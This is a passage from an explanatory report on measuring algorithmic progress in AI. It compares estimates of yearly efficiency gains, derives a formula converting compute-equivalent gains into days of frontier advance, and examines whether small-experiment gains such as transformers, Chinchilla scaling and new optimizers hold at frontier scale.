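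The estimated rate could also be too high. In Whitfill's example, Anthropic and xAI compete to release the best model. If Anthropic's algorithms are good enough to win with a modest amount of data, it has no reason to use more. Good algorithms then appear alongside small datasets, which makes extra data look less useful than it is and raises the estimate.

Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the original study. He set the true rate of progress in using data at 45% a year. The method gave an estimate of 16.5% when better algorithms tended to be used with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they tended to be used with smaller datasets (a correlation of −0.5). The exact numbers depend on his guess about how much developers differ in efficiency, but the simulation shows that the error can be large in either direction.

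Some evidence suggests that the published estimate is too high. In controlled experiments, where researchers vary the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed, the exponent β is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit puts it at about 0.04. The method divides by β to get the rate of progress, so the lower value could overstate that rate by a factor of about nine. The rate here is the logarithm of the yearly factor, so a full correction would shrink a factor of 3 to 3^(1/9), or about 1.13. Training would then be getting only 13% more efficient each year.

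Ho has called this criticism potentially devastating. But Whitfill offers the factor of nine only as a first pass, since the experiments and the historical data differ in many other ways. The original paper attributed the low exponent to the scale of the models in its dataset. A few months after his note, Whitfill also endorsed the estimate of 3.5. That estimate relies on historical data too, so it is open to the same objection, but his endorsement suggests that he doesn't consider 13% the likely figure.

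### Comparing developers with themselves

One partial remedy is to estimate a separate level of efficiency for each developer. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and divided the models into three release periods. Their regression splits each model's score into the effects of training compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to the model.

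One study found that progress shared across the field raised effective compute by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods it covered. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the yearly factor is roughly 3.5. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the total factor was 11, which gives a yearly factor of a little over 4.

These rates are close to the earlier estimates of 3 to 3.5, even though the regression controls for lasting differences between developers. But the kind of selection Whitfill describes can still occur within a company. After controlling for developer and date, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. The estimate is still biased if a company tends to use its best methods on its smallest or largest models.

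Efficiency also varied widely between developers. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 61 times as efficiently. Microsoft is known for its small Phi models, which rely heavily on synthetic data (training text written by other models). As with Orca, part of Microsoft's apparent advantage may come from the compute used to train those other models.

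Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. In their data, the training compute of the top-scoring model rose by a factor of nearly 5,000, compared with a factor of 7.5 from shared progress. This conclusion depends on their starting point, Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from 2023. GPT-4, released in March of that year, was more capable and trained with far more compute, so the factor of 5,000 doesn't describe the growth of the world's largest training runs. If frontier compute grew fivefold a year, it rose by a factor of about 14 over the same 1.6 years. Measured in logarithms, compute then accounts for a little over half of the combined growth, and shared efficiency improvements for the rest.

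### Catching up with a wasteful leader

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected to Scher's high figures for a different reason. A line that tracks the least training compute used to reach a given capability has to start with the first model that reached it. If that model used more compute than it needed, progress over the next few models will seem very rapid. Shah gave Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 as examples, saying their developers had probably used a lot of compute to make up for weaker algorithms. He wanted separate rates for catching up with models like these and for catching up with the GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

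In Scher's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band of scores as Grok 3 about a week later, with far less estimated compute. Scher acknowledged that the field didn't make an order of magnitude of progress in that week.

But when he repeated the analysis without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, the weighted average fell only from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. He also pointed to several scores where neither model had set the starting point and the yearly factor was still between 16 and 26. Shah accepted that the two models weren't driving the result, though he thought the drop to 44 was large for such a small change in the data.

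Shah still expects the method to overstate progress, because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks and test questions leak into training data over time. Reasoning models also move some of the compute from training to use, where the method doesn't count it. But he thinks 3 is too low for catch-up progress. Scher and Shah both forecast how far the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall in the year to September 2026. Scher's central estimate was a factor of 20, and Shah's was about 13.

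The compute needed to match an existing model has probably been falling by a factor of 10 or more a year. We can't infer from this rate how fast better methods push the frontier forward. Unlike the leader, followers can train on the outputs of a more capable model and know in advance that the capability is achievable. On the other hand, more compute may bring smaller and smaller improvements at the frontier, which would make better algorithms especially valuable there.

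The frontier rate is harder to measure because observing it directly would require someone to train a model with today's largest budget and last year's methods. Companies have little reason to spend that much on a model they know will be worse, so researchers train old designs at small scale and extrapolate, or use statistical models like those above.

### Algorithms, data and hardware tuning

If efficiency improves by a factor of 10 a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho himself finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are.

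Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the core learning algorithm has improved far less than the headline rates suggest. He considers the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data major advances. He estimates that everything else since 2018 adds up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. Besides mixture-of-experts, he roughly estimates that five smaller changes contributed a combined factor of less than 1.5, and that tricks he hasn't listed contributed perhaps another factor of 2.

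He assigns much of the remaining progress to better data and to hardware tuning, which makes a particular training setup run faster on particular chips. Tuning can save perhaps a factor of 20 if the first version was careless, but the savings can't compound forever, because a chip can't do useful work more than 100% of the time and developers can't store a number in less than one bit.

For similar reasons, Byrnes is sceptical of Dario Amodei's 2025 guess that algorithmic progress was running at about 4x a year. Amodei's team had published a figure of 1.68x a year in 2020, and he thought the pace had since increased. Seven years at 4x a year would give a total of about 16,000x. Even if the rate was lower at first, Byrnes thinks Amodei must have in mind a total of at least 3,000x, and suspects that it includes tuning gains that also appear as growth in compute.

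Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. For $73, nanochat produces a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, so the cost fell by a factor of roughly 600 in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this could be a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning and 8 from better data. Without the hardware, the factor is 100, or about 1.9 a year. The split is guesswork, and a model the size of GPT-2 is weak evidence about the frontier, but the example shows how training costs can fall a lot without any great discovery in algorithms.

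Ho largely agrees about data, and credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument that most "algorithmic progress" is really data progress. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected and often synthetic text, and they spend billions of dollars on data. But Ho isn't sure that data explains everything, because some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find rapid progress. Another possibility is that a few old innovations save a larger share of compute as models grow, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues from small-scale experiments.

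An improvement counts toward the frontier advance whether it came from a new algorithm or a better dataset, provided that leading developers could use it. Byrnes accepts that better data has almost certainly improved the best models' benchmark scores. Dividing a technique's gain by his 30% a year would ignore this progress and make the technique look more important than it was. His figure is better suited to estimating how long researchers working only on architectures and training algorithms would need to find a gain of the same size.

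His argument also shows why the gain and the rate need to be measured with the same metric. Better data can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss much, so if an experiment measured a technique's gain as a drop in loss, the fairest comparison is with a rate based on loss.

### Averaging unlike rates

Since the estimates vary so much, it is tempting to average them. The most recent attempt is by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from October 2026 on whether AI research could accelerate itself without more chips or people. It combines four rates, expressed as natural logarithms so that they can be added:

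- 1.17 a year (a factor of 3.2) for the fall in the cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware;
- 0.99 (a factor of 2.7) for language-model pretraining, from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study;
- 0.92 (a factor of 2.5) for image classifiers;
- 0.09 (a factor of 1.1) for only those language-model innovations whose benefit doesn't depend on scale.

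Running costs get half the weight, and each of the other three gets a sixth. The result is 0.92, or a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

Tadepalli gives running costs the most weight because they determine how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. Only the other three rates are relevant to the cost of training, and their simple average is 0.67, or a factor of just under 2. That average isn't a good estimate either, because it mixes image classifiers with language models and the last rate excludes most of the improvement at large scale by design.

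Before any adjustment, the price of reaching a fixed capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. These declines partly reflect cheaper hardware, changes in what companies charge, and developers training smaller models for longer to make them cheaper to run. They don't show that training a new frontier model has become 900 times more efficient.

### Growth in training compute

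Estimates of compute growth agree much more closely. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI found in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, and by about 5 for the largest language models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth over the past decade at a factor of about 4 a year, with compute per dollar rising by a factor of about 1.5 and spending by about 2.5.

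Training compute has grown less evenly of late. Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. GPT-5, for example, used less compute than Grok 4. Published figures may understate the growth, because companies have been expanding reinforcement learning and other post-training, for which they publish few numbers. Ho thinks better data is a more likely explanation for the recent improvement than innovations that help only at larger scale, which can't explain much of it if scale hardly changed.

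Effective-compute growth is the growth in training compute multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies 1.5, 2.5 and 3 to get 11.25, which it rounds down to a factor of 10 a year. With training compute growing fivefold, effective compute grows by a factor of 15 if algorithmic efficiency triples, 30 if it grows sixfold, and 50 if it grows tenfold.

This multiplication assumes that an algorithmic improvement is worth the same at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that if algorithms improve faster at frontier scale than at small scale, a given percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency and the same percentage rise in compute can have different effects on capability. Some apparent algorithmic progress may also exist only because compute grew. Multiplying the two rates still describes the past reasonably well, because compute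 and algorithmic efficiency were both growing, but it is less reliable for forecasting a period when compute doesn't grow.

If compute growth paused, each technique would bring AI forward by more days. With an algorithmic factor of 6, effective compute would grow by a factor of 6 a year instead of 30, so a fixed gain would be worth nearly twice as many days. Algorithmic progress might slow as well. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, developers need growing amounts of compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the rate at which capability improves.

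### Choosing a rate

Ho and colleagues' factor of 3 a year is the best match for calculating the research-time equivalent of a pretraining technique whose gain was measured in loss. It is a historical average up to 2023, and Whitfill's criticism means the true rate could be a good deal lower. For a gain measured on benchmarks, the factor of 6 from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is more suitable. Ho's factor of 10 makes sense for recent progress as a whole, including post-training, but it is a guess.

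Calculating the frontier advance requires the growth rate of effective compute. A reasonable central range is a factor of 15 to 50 a year, with lower values for any period when training compute grew slowly. Because the conversion uses logarithms, going from 15 to 50 cuts the number of days by only about 30%, while a research-time equivalent falls by more than half when the rate goes from 3 to 10.

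Scher's figures of 16 to 60 apply to estimates of how soon other developers can afford an existing capability. A government that regulates training runs above a certain size needs such estimates because, as *The Closing Window* points out, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Using 60 instead of 3 to calculate a technique's research-time equivalent would understate the technique's importance by a factor of almost four.

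## How is the gain converted into days?

A compute-equivalent gain multiplies effective compute once, while the rest of AI progress multiplies it every year. We convert the gain into days by calculating how long the rest of AI progress would have taken to multiply effective compute by the same amount.

### Deriving the formula

Let E be the effective compute of the leading models today and g the factor by which it grows each year. Without a new technique, effective compute reaches E × g^t after t years. If leading developers adopt a technique with a CEG of m today, effective compute reaches m × E × g^t instead.

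Now choose any higher level of effective compute. The frontier would have reached it after t₀ years without the technique and reaches it after t₁ years with it. The level is the same in both cases, so

m × E × g^(t₁) = E × g^(t₀).

Dividing both sides by E and taking logarithms gives ln(m) + t₁ × ln(g) = t₀ × ln(g). The difference t₀ − t₁ is therefore ln(m) ÷ ln(g) years, and

frontier advance = 365 × ln(m) ÷ ln(g) days.

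The formula contains neither the starting point E nor the chosen level, so the lead is the same at every later level. The formula also doesn't depend on how steeply capability rises with effective compute. It holds as long as a given amount of effective compute produces the same capability with or without the technique.

For a small gain, ln(m) is close to m − 1, so the number of days is approximately 365 × (m − 1) ÷ ln(g). This shortcut overstates the days by about 2% for a gain of 1.05, 10% for a gain of 1.2, and 44% for a gain of 2, so large gains need the full formula.

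The logarithm of g matters even for small gains, because growth compounds. If g is 15, effective compute grows by about 0.74% a day, so a 5% rise takes nearly a week. Dividing 5% by the full year's growth of 1,400% would give only 1.3 days, which is too low because most of that growth comes late in the year, on top of the growth that came before.

Logarithms also make it easy to combine independent techniques. Their gains multiply, so their days add up.

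### Research time and frontier time

The same formula gives the research-time equivalent when g is algorithmic efficiency growth, and the frontier advance when g is effective-compute growth.

The table assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year and training compute by a factor of 5, so effective compute grows by a factor of 15.

| Compute-equivalent gain (m) | Research-time equivalent (g = 3) | Frontier advance (g = 15) |
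|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 3.3 days | 1.3 days |
| 1.05 | 16 days | 6.6 days |
| 1.2 | 61 days | 25 days |
| 2 | 230 days | 93 days |
| 10 | 765 days | 310 days |

A hypothetical technique with a CEG of 1.05 has a research-time equivalent of 16 days. Its frontier advance is only 6.6 days, because companies are adding chips at the same time.

A gain of this size is a small part of a year's algorithmic progress. If all of that progress came from 5% improvements, the field would need 22 or 23 of them a year to triple efficiency.

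If training compute stopped growing, for example because chip factories couldn't keep up or governments capped the size of training runs, g would fall from 15 to 3 and the invented technique would bring the frontier forward by 16 days. If the shortage of compute also slowed research, the technique would bring the frontier forward by more than 16 days.

By contrast, with g at 50, the top of the central range for recent years, the invented technique is worth 4.6 days.

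Recent spending gives a rough check on the fivefold growth in training compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed estimates that compute spending was growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI. If a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, the two companies' compute is growing by factors of about 6 and 4.5. This evidence is only indirect, because the spending covers serving customers as well as training.

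The rate should come from several years of releases, because training compute doesn't rise with every model. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year, so estimating g from those two models alone would suggest that training compute was shrinking. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute because it was under pressure from competitors and found it quicker to scale up post-training on a smaller model.

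### Converting a score with the Epoch Capabilities Index

Sometimes the only evidence for a technique is that it raised a model's score. Dividing that gain by the frontier's yearly rise on the same scale converts it into time. If the frontier rises by 10 points a year and a technique adds 1 point, the technique is worth a tenth of a year, or about 37 days. This can be simpler than converting the score into compute and then the compute into days, and each of those conversions adds error.

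Converting a gain into days requires a scale on which the frontier rises in a roughly straight line. Ordinary benchmarks work poorly because scores flatten out near zero and 100%. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index or the logarithm of METR's time horizon instead.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. It comes from the same work as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose authors chose a single scale mainly for simplicity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

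expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))).

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope α describes how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch estimates all of these numbers together from the published scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

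Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The trend for earlier, non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. A one-point gain therefore equals about 26 days of progress at the recent pace, or about 61 days at the old one.

The frontier has since stayed close to the recent trend. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026. That is 16 points above GPT-5, which came out about thirteen months earlier, or nearly 15 points a year. At 14 to 15 points a year, one point equals about 25 days of progress.

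The arrival of reasoning models lets us compare this route with the compute formula. In September 2024, Epoch's trend line for reasoning models started nearly 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models. At the old rate, the frontier would have taken about nine months to rise that far. Ho and Berg's central estimate for reasoning models was a CEG of about 10, which the formula with g at 15 converts into 310 days, or about ten months. The match is partly luck, since their estimates ranged from 1 to 100 and the scores of the first reasoning models are themselves uncertain by several points. But it suggests that the two routes give similar results for a large gain. Neither figure includes the faster growth that followed.

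Epoch changed its statistical method on 4 November 2026, after calculating the rate of 14 points a year. The old method estimated uncertainty by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data. The new method is Bayesian, so it produces a probability distribution for each model's capability. Epoch reports the mean of that distribution and a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the method's assumptions. The new method also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others.

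The revision may slightly alter the 14-point rate, but it can't change the number of points between the two models that fix the scale. Those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, came out 413 days apart, so each point took about 21 days on average. That is less than 25 days because the period includes the jump when reasoning models arrived.

The index is too imprecise to measure small gains. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day in April 2026, and they scored 158.7 and 161.7 in Epoch's September data. The 3-point difference corresponds to 79 days, but the 90% intervals overlap, running from 156.4 to 161.5 for GPT-5.5 and from 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The invented technique, worth 6.6 days, would raise a model's ECI by only about a quarter of a point, which is too little to detect in these scores.

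### When a benchmark gain doesn't move the index

The same rise in score corresponds to different numbers of ECI points on different benchmarks. Epoch compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have the same difficulty on Epoch's scale, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08, so going from 50% to 60% takes about 2 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 5 on WeirdML. At 14 ECI points a year, these gains correspond to 50 and 132 days.

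Both figures assume that the benchmark gain reflects improvement across all of the model's capabilities. But a technique that helps only with abstract puzzles could raise the ARC-AGI score by 10 percentage points and leave every other score unchanged. If the index were based on ten equally informative benchmarks, it would then rise by about 0.2 points, equivalent to 5 days instead of 50.

Leading models have uneven strengths. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index but 3 points behind on Epoch's software engineering index, scoring 164 to Fable's 167. If both indices rise at 14 points a year, Astra was about seven weeks ahead overall and eleven weeks behind in software engineering. A technique that raised only Astra's software engineering score by a point or two wouldn't have advanced the frontier there, because Astra would still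 have trailed Fable.

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. The most reliable way to measure a technique's gain with the index is therefore to test the same model with and without the technique on a broad set of benchmarks, including some that the technique's inventors didn't choose.

### Converting a longer time horizon

METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures capability by the length of tasks. It pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, not two hours of the agent's, since agents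 are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fits the growth in time horizons much better than a straight line does. The conversion therefore uses a ratio and a doubling time:

days = doubling time × ln(new horizon ÷ old horizon) ÷ ln(2).

In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled every 196 days over the full series, which begins with GPT-2, and every 89 days for models since 2024. A technique that makes the horizon 10% longer therefore equals 27 days of progress at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

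A doubling time of about four months may be a better guide to recent progress than 89 days. METR published the 89-day figure before it corrected a measurement mistake in March 2026. Epoch's index, the ECI, also suggests slower growth. When it launched, a 5-point rise corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days. With a doubling time of four months, a 10% longer horizon equals 17 days of progress.

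METR thinks it probably overestimates how long its tasks take an expert, because the people it hires have less background knowledge than someone who does similar work every day. This matters less for our conversion, because an error that lengthened every task time by the same factor would cancel when we divide one horizon by another.

The harder problem is that the tasks are now too easy to measure the best models reliably. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described its enlarged task set as nearly saturated, and since May it has warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By mid-August it had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Researchers can still test a technique on a weaker model with a time horizon of an hour or two. But to convert the result into days at today's frontier, they have to assume that the technique helps a stronger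 model as much and that the old trend has continued.

The tasks also come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons were very different. A technique that lengthens the horizon on programming tasks may lengthen it much less on other kinds of work.

### What the conversion assumes

The formula assumes that effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate, and the two direct routes assume that the recent trend continues. OpenAI data published in November 2026 show how much a trend can change. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) disclosed the pretraining losses of a series of the company's models, which measure how well each model predicts code kept out of the training data, and proposed loss as a common measure of progress.

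In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A technique that lowers the loss by 0.003 would therefore be worth 50 days of progress at the old pace and 7 days at the new one.

This evidence doesn't justify making ln(g) seven times larger in the compute formula. If g had been 15 before the change, it would now be more than 100 million, which isn't credible. Before 2026, OpenAI was putting more effort into post-training, so its effective compute for pretraining may have grown much more slowly than 15-fold a year. The newer models may also have trained on data that happens to resemble the test code. The new trend covers only a few months at one company.

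The conversion also depends on what caused the acceleration. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to AI automating the work. Each new technique will be worth fewer days than before if those investments have permanently raised the growth rate, but the old rate may return if they produced a single large jump.

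Epoch's index began rising faster in September 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but OpenAI's pretraining loss continued to fall slowly for more than a year. When the loss began to fall faster in 2026, the index showed no comparable change. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, predicted a score of about 165 for early September, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The rate used to convert a gain into days therefore has to come from the same period as the gain and use the same metric.

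The formula also assumes that the gain adds to other progress, because the derivation keeps g the same after developers adopt the technique. This would be wrong if the technique did the same job as an improvement that developers already use, or if it took researchers away from something equally valuable. The gain must also apply to all of training. If a technique makes only pretraining 5% more efficient, and pretraining takes half of a run's compute, the whole run becomes about 2.4% more efficient and the frontier advance is about 3 days instead of 6.6.

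Finally, the formula assumes that the leading developers use the technique fully and immediately, that it works as well in their largest models as in the experiment, and that nobody would otherwise have found it later. A delay in adoption alone doesn't reduce the eventual lead. If a company is halfway through a three-month training run when the invented technique comes out, it may have to wait for the next run to use it. The frontier gains nothing in the meantime, and then moves 6.6 days ahead of where it would have been.

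## Does a gain measured in a small experiment hold in the largest models?

The formula for days assumes that a technique saves the same share of compute in the largest models as in the experiment that measured the saving. Researchers can rarely check this, because a frontier training run uses millions of times more compute than most published experiments. They have to infer the gain at the frontier from how it changes across smaller models.

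The most detailed attempt is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues. They wanted to find the individual improvements behind the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues attributed to better algorithms between 2012 and 2023.

### Small gains in a small model

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component and measure the effect. They trained a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, then replaced one component at a time with an older version. They retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, for each version. They then compared how much compute the versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

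Every change tested had a CEG below 2. The largest, 1.87, came from normalising the numbers before each block of the network instead of after it. Replacing the older stochastic gradient descent with AdamW, now the usual optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters after each batch of text), gave 1.67. Rotary position embedding gave 1.44 over the encoding in the original transformer, and SwiGLU, a newer activation function, gave 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

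The complete modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also included rough estimates from the literature for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). The combined gain was a factor of about 76, which is 290 times too small to explain the factor of 22,000.

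### Why a steeper curve makes the gain grow

If we subtract the loss that no amount of compute removes and plot the rest against training compute, with compute on the horizontal axis and both scales logarithmic, each training method appears as a falling straight line. The CEG is the horizontal distance between the old method's line and the new one's. When the lines are parallel, this distance is the same everywhere, so a gain measured in a small experiment also holds for a large model.

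If the new method's line is steeper, the gain grows with compute. The lines cross at some smaller amount of compute, below which the new method is worse than the old one. If the new line is shallower, the gain shrinks as compute grows, and past the crossing the new method is worse.

Suppose the removable part of the loss falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one. The gain is then proportional to C^(1 − a/b), where C is the old method's compute. It grows with compute if b is larger than a, and shrinks if b is smaller.

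Gundlach and colleagues measured these slopes by training LSTMs and transformers ranging from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's gain by about 1.9. The gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4, which takes the LSTM roughly 100 times more compute to reach. Extending the lines to the compute developers used in 2017, when the transformer came out, gives a gain of about 77.

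With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, these three gains convert into 279, 454 and 585 days. A single CEG for the transformer, such as Ho and colleagues' 7.2 or the XLab team's 10 to 50, therefore means little without the amount of compute it applies to.

The other architectural changes barely altered the slope. A "retro" transformer, with four components returned to roughly their 2017 versions, had an exponent of 0.089. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from those components as constant, which is reasonable over the range they tested. But over a millionfold increase in compute, the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 would multiply the gain by about 1.8. An experimenter could easily miss a slope difference that small and get the frontier gain badly wrong as a result.

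### A gain that is invisible at one scale

Early advice on how to balance model size and training data had the same problem, even though it involved no change in architecture. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a bigger model. With ten times the compute, a developer following their formula would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that size and data should grow at about the same rate.

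Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of this switch from published formulas instead of training models. Their equation gives a gain of almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. At our rate of 15 times per year, those gains equal roughly zero days, 176 days and more than a year. A careful experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have found that the two recipes were equally good.

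The calculation assumes that DeepMind's formula is correct and that developers followed Kaplan's advice until 2022. Nobody knows how many did, so the 3.7 measures the gain from the correction for a developer who had followed the old advice exactly.

### Rebuilding the historical total

Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that moving from LSTMs to transformers trained on Kaplan's advice gives a gain of a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7, and everything else they included a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the slopes.

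If this is right, much of the apparently steady progress came from two old discoveries, which became more useful as developers bought more compute. A developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP would have seen a total gain of perhaps a factor of 20 over the decade, less than the factor of 32 that the study attributes to ten years of better hardware.

The total is much less certain than the 88% share. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, but the conclusions extend to 10²³. Anson Ho calls this a heroic extrapolation in Epoch AI's newsletter. Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the total is by changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the two big changes still made up most of it.

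The LSTM's slope is the weakest part. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses an earlier version of the study with slightly different fits, gives the transformer's gain at 2017 compute as 91 instead of 77.

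Mixture-of-experts adds an error in the other direction, because Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of 2, which is probably too low for the largest models. Forethought cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute. One puts it at 7 for 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20 for only 10²⁰. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), from the XLab team, mentions a DeepSeek model that matched a conventional one with 40% of the compute, a gain of 2.5. These estimates disagree too much to support one curve. A gain of 2 converts to 93 days, and a gain of 20 converts to 404 days.

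The study also leaves out post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened. Forethought suspects that the gain from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers depends strongly on scale, because a model has to solve some of the problems before training can reward it. A failure in a small experiment is therefore poor evidence about a large model. There is no good way to correct for the difference in scale, because nobody has published a curve of the gain against compute for this kind of training.

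### Optimizers that help less in larger models

A technique's gain can also shrink, and the best-studied case is the search for a better optimizer than AdamW. Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer reaches the same loss as AdamW up to twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these optimizers with AdamW, tuning each one separately and training models of up to 1.2 billion parameters.

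The best new optimizers, such as Muon and SOAP, treat a layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting each number separately. Their advantage shrank as the models grew. The table shows the highest speed-ups Wen and colleagues report at each model size, converted into days assuming effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

| Parameters | Speed-up over AdamW | Frontier advance if that speed-up held |
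|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 1.4 | 45 days |
| 300–520 million | about 1.3 | 35 days |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1 | 13 days |
| 7 billion (extrapolated, Muon only) | slightly below 1 | none |

Even 13 days may be an overestimate. Wen and colleagues mainly counted the training text each optimizer needed, but the matrix calculations can increase the computation per step by up to 10%. With a speed-up of 1.1, a 10% overhead would cancel the whole gain. At 1.2 billion parameters, the model trained with Muon also did no better than the AdamW model on ten ordinary benchmarks.

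Many of the earlier claims of a twofold speed-up came from weak baselines. Wen and colleagues took an AdamW training recipe that several of those papers had used and changed only the learning rate, which made AdamW train about twice as fast. A paper that compared a new optimizer with the untuned recipe could have reported a twofold speed-up even if the optimizer was no better than AdamW.

The decline with size may have a similar cause. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the new optimizers' hyperparameters were badly tuned in the larger models. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses, such as the learning rate. Trying many values on a large model takes too much compute, so developers tune a small model and use a rule to carry the settings over, but a rule that works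 for AdamW may not work for Muon.

Qiu and colleagues found a steady speed-up of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they adjusted each optimizer's settings using rules worked out for that optimizer. The advantage quickly disappeared when they kept the small model's settings unchanged. When they gave Muon a rule that suits AdamW, its speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times, close to what Wen and colleagues had found.

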